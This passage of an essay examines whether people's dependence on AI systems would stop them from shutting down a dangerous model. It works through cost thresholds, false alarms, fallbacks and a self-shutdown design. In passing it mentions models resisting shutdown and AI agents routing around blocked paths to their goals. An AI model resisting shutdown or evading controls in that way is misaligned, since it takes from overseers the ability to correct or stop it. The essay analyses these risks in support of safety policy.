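| $1 trillion | 10% |
| $10 trillion | 100% |

The first cost is about nine times what the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest American companies. The last cost represents Kaczynski's claim. If stopping is as bad as the catastrophe, no evidence can justify stopping.

The rule also shows when dependence matters most. Suppose the people responsible for a widely used model start with a 0.1% probability that it will cause the catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 999. They then see a series of independent warning signs, each three times as likely to appear if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, each sign multiplies the odds by three.

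| Warning signs | Odds | Probability | If stopping costs $50 billion | If stopping costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | Continue | Continue |
| 1 | 3 to 999 | 0.3% | Continue | Continue |
| 2 | 9 to 999 | 0.9% | Stop | Continue |
| 3 | 27 to 999 | 2.6% | Stop | Continue |
| 4 | 81 to 999 | 7.5% | Stop | Continue |
| 5 | 243 to 999 | 19.6% | Stop | Stop |

If a sign appears every two weeks, greater dependence delays the shutdown by six weeks. But if the first sign is 200 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, the probability that the model is dangerous jumps to almost 17%, and the people in charge should stop it at once at either level of dependence. Dependence changes the decision only while the probability is between 0.5% and 10%, when a reasonable person could still think the signs meant nothing.

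The delay can also prolong itself. If more firms adopt the model during those weeks and the cost of stopping rises to $2 trillion, the probability required to justify stopping becomes 20%, and the fifth sign is no longer quite enough to reach it.

The rule treats p and C as known, but the people who estimate them often have something at stake. The provider knows most about the danger and has a reason to understate it. Its customers know most about the cost and may overstate it, as German industry apparently did with gas. The rule also assumes that the stop works. If copies of the model are running elsewhere and a stop averts only half the harm, the probability needed to justify stopping doubles.

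The rule is less useful for human extinction. If somebody values that harm at a thousand times $10 trillion, a stop costing $1 trillion is justified when the probability of extinction is above 0.01%, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely. Druzin and colleagues would rely instead on the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible harm. That is a good reason to act early. Once people depend on the system, though, stopping it abruptly could also cause serious and uncertain harm, so the principle seems to count against both stopping the system and leaving it on. Critics have long made this complaint about the principle.

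### False alarms and who pays for them

Anyone who follows the rule will order many unnecessary stops. Suppose an authority stops a system whenever the probability of catastrophe is 2% and the stop costs $50 billion. In 50 such cases, it should expect 49 false alarms and one real danger. The stops cost $2.5 trillion in total and avert $10 trillion of harm, so the policy is clearly worthwhile. But people will see every disruption and may mistake the averted catastrophe for another false alarm. The official who ordered the stops might well be dismissed after five or six of them.

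Barnett and Scher recognize that false alarms could be damaging and list the right balance between stopping too often and too rarely as an open question. Dependence makes the balance harder to find because each false alarm does more damage, so the public loses patience sooner. One benefit of a false alarm is that it tests every fallback at once, so firms learn which ones don't work. If they then repair them, the next stop does less damage.

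Short stops can reduce the problem. Suppose there have been three warning signs, so the probability is 2.6%, and a full stop would cost $1 trillion. Under the rule, the authority would continue. But a three-day stop might cost only $10 billion and give investigators a one-in-ten chance of finding the danger if it exists. If they find it, the authority can order the full stop and avert $10 trillion of harm for $1 trillion, a net gain of $9 trillion. Multiplying that gain by 2.6% and by one tenth gives an expected benefit of nearly $24 billion, more than twice the cost of the short stop.

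This example assumes that investigators could not learn as much while the system was running. It also assumes that people can manage without it for three days, as they can in many office functions but not in some hospital ones. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were short stops of this kind, though they caused the public almost no disruption.

The people who decide whether to shut down a model may also face different costs from everyone else. Suppose a provider is worth $100 billion, would lose $10 billion by shutting down its model, and would be bankrupted by a catastrophe. It would be rational for the provider to shut down the model only if the probability of catastrophe were above 10%. For society as a whole, a shutdown would cost $50 billion and a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of harm, so the right threshold is 0.5%. The provider's threshold is twenty times as high because most of the harm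 would fall on other people.

A government that stops its own companies has a similar problem, since its country bears the losses while other countries share the protection and perhaps take the customers. Within a country, a stop that closes a small clinic may hardly affect a bank with a second system. A total in dollars hides this difference and can also hide deaths like those in the Spanish blackout. Compensation would make a stop fairer and probably easier to order, as it did when Germany paid its gas customers, but it would not help a patient who needed the clinic that day.

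### Stopping training but not use

The most direct way to make a halt less disruptive is to keep running the services people depend on. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international agreement that would ban training runs above a certain size, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, and restrict research that could get around the limit. People could keep using existing models unless they were catastrophically dangerous. Barnett explicitly presents this as a way to reduce the material and political burdens of restraint.

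Halting training while leaving existing models in use is a good reply to much of the objection. If this costs one twentieth as much as stopping all use of large models, governments can justify it at one twentieth of the probability of harm. They could therefore act while the evidence was still ambiguous, when dependence would otherwise delay them most. Investors who built data centers on the assumption that models will keep improving would still lose money, but hospitals would keep the tools they already use.

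The plan stops working if a model already in use is dangerous. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop a model that would, or be modified to do either. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but running it takes only a few. The leading published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Governments would then have to monitor or restrict use as well, including on small clusters, and dependence would again be an obstacle.

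People could also lose access to AI systems because governments do not trust one another. Barnett suggests that if governments cannot tell from outside whether a data center is training a model or only running one, they might as a last resort disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival states check that the power is off. Customers would then lose even harmless services.

Barnett rates loss of control through social dependence as difficult to reverse, and continued progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse. The removals of CFCs and Russian gas support that distinction, since people can rebuild an alternative to something they depend on but cannot forget a discovery. He also argues that nobody will recognize the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. This advice is easier to accept for training than for use, because a false alarm about training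 mostly delays future products.

### Paying for fallbacks in advance

If a dangerous model is already in use, the remaining option is to make its loss bearable. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that independent fallbacks, retained human expertise and tested changeover procedures can make interruption less harmful. They treat dependence and fallbacks as two of the factors that determine whether people can intervene, along with the ability to see what a system is doing, find and isolate its components, and get the authority to act. They do not quantify any of these factors.

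The decision rule can give a rough estimate of what fallbacks are worth. Suppose a country spends $20 billion a year on them, and this lowers the cost of a stop from $1 trillion to $200 billion. The probability required to justify a stop falls from 10% to 2%, so the authority in the earlier example would act after three warning signs instead of five. Even ignoring the benefit of stopping sooner, the program saves $800 billion whenever a stop is necessary, so it pays for itself if the chance of needing one exceeds 2.5% a year.

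A fallback also makes it practical to stop a system before anyone understands what is wrong with it. Sienicki and Sienicki mention automatic limits and precautionary shutdowns that respond to warning signals alone. Nuclear reactors already shut themselves down when their instruments give certain readings, and the operators look for the cause afterward. Homes usually keep their electricity when this happens because grid operators hold enough reserve to replace their largest generating unit. Without that reserve, plant operators would be under strong pressure to make the reactor's safety system less sensitive.

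For AI, the reserve would have to be unaffected by the danger that prompted the shutdown. Moving customers from one large model to another helps if the first provider has made a mistake, but not if the fault is in something both models share, such as a training method or an infected piece of software. In that case the reserve has to be older software or people, and only tests like the freight company's three-day trial can show whether they are ready.

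A company that pays for such a reserve shares the benefits with others. The freight company pays eight clerks to stay in practice, but the whole country benefits if a government can shut down the company's AI provider without stopping the ports. Left to themselves, firms will therefore probably keep fewer fallbacks than society needs, and the gap will grow as AI becomes cheaper than clerks. Governments could require fallbacks or subsidize them, as they do with emergency oil stocks, but few have started to do this for AI outside finance.

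### A system that switches itself off

Conitzer examines a proposal in which the shutdown itself becomes the risk. Developers would give an AI system the primary goal of being switched off and place it inside two barriers, with an off switch between them. They would make the inner barrier weak enough for a system with any ability they considered dangerous to reach the switch, but strong enough to stop any other system. A system that couldn't reach the switch would settle for its secondary goal of doing useful work.

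The proposal avoids the delay caused by human reluctance, because no official has to decide anything. But Conitzer describes how the system could work well for years and people could come to depend on it completely, perhaps for their survival. Then one day it would reach the switch and shut itself off. The safety device itself would cause the harm, without warning, much as a blackout does.

One response to a shutdown is to go back to an earlier, less capable model. Conitzer thinks this might work if the damage from the shutdown was not too immediate. However, if the system reached the switch because of something new in the world, such as a widely publicized discovery, earlier models might use the same discovery to switch themselves off too. To reduce this risk, he suggests building the inner barrier from puzzles where "either you get it right away or you never will", so that a shutdown would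 come early, before many people depended on the system.

He also worries that people might then turn the system back on with a stronger barrier, and that they would be most tempted to do this if they could not manage without the system. So even if the shutdown requires no human decision, people must still decide afterwards whether to turn the system back on, when customers are already waiting for the service to return.

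### What the objection has to assume

Models might also resist being shut down, but Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that existing arguments based on this resistance need substantial further assumptions and evidence to support fears of an existential catastrophe. Social dependence is a separate obstacle to shutdown, and arguments based on it need their own assumptions.

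For dependence to prevent a necessary shutdown, people must depend on the particular system that is dangerous, and still depend on it when the danger appears. A smaller step, such as withdrawing one model, must not be enough. The decision-makers must also fear the consequences of a shutdown so much that they continue when they should stop. In late 2026, there is little public evidence that all of this is true of any AI system. The Pentagon came closest when it kept using Claude during a war despite calling its supplier a risk, but it was replacing the model at the same time.

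People's everyday reluctance to switch a system off doesn't show what they would do in an emergency. A bank that won't give up its chatbot over a rumor might disconnect it within minutes if it began emptying customers' accounts. Thorstad similarly distinguishes how AI agents behave in ordinary tests from how they would behave when a catastrophe was at stake. The objection from dependence is strongest when a serious danger looks ordinary for a long time.

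Thorstad also discusses the "safety tax", the performance that developers give up to make a system safer. Having clerks practice a job that software normally does is a tax of this kind. If the assumptions behind the objection are false, society could pay for a lot of practice it never needs. The $20 billion program is worth its cost only if the chance of a stop is high enough, and nobody has measured that chance.

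### Systems that societies already cannot switch off

Optimists can accept the objection from dependence but deny that it is alarming. Societies already live with systems they cannot switch off, including electricity, water treatment and electronic payments, and roughly half the world's people eat food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertilizer. On this view, losing the ability to switch a system off is not in itself a catastrophe, because societies lost that ability for some systems generations ago without one.

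This is a fair answer to anyone who treats dependence as the disaster, but it is weaker evidence that the next system will be safe. Suppose, generously, that ten such systems have each run for 100 years without destroying civilization. When something has not happened in n trials, statisticians often take 3/n as a rough upper limit on its probability. Counting each of the 1,000 years of operation as a trial gives a limit of 0.3% a year, or about 14% over 50 years. The record therefore doesn't rule out a 14% risk of losing civilization, which few people would accept. It is also biased, because if such a system had destroyed civilization, nobody would be here to count it.

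People also control these systems without switching them off completely. A country can't do without electricity, but it can close any one power station and replace it while the others run. AI might be similar if many different models share the work and a fault in one doesn't affect the others. The September 2026 outages, in which two competitors may have relied on the same site, are a reason to check whether the models are as separate as they look.

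The comparison is less convincing for AI systems that act on goals. Engineers can study how a power grid fails and often prevent the same failure from happening again. Unlike a power grid, an AI agent chooses among actions according to their likely results, whether or not it is conscious, so blocking one harmful route to its goal may lead it to take another that nobody has studied. We can learn little about that kind of failure from accident records for pipes and cables.

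Large institutions are a closer match. States, armies and corporations pursue goals, and people rely on them too much to abolish them. They also have a much worse record than electricity, including wars and famines that killed tens of millions. People have kept some of them tolerable partly because the institutions needed people too. Soldiers could refuse to fire, workers could strike and customers could go elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could do the work of all these people. If it did, people would still depend on the institutions but would have less power to restrain them by refusing to cooperate, much as Winner's household depends on an electricity company that would barely notice losing its custom.
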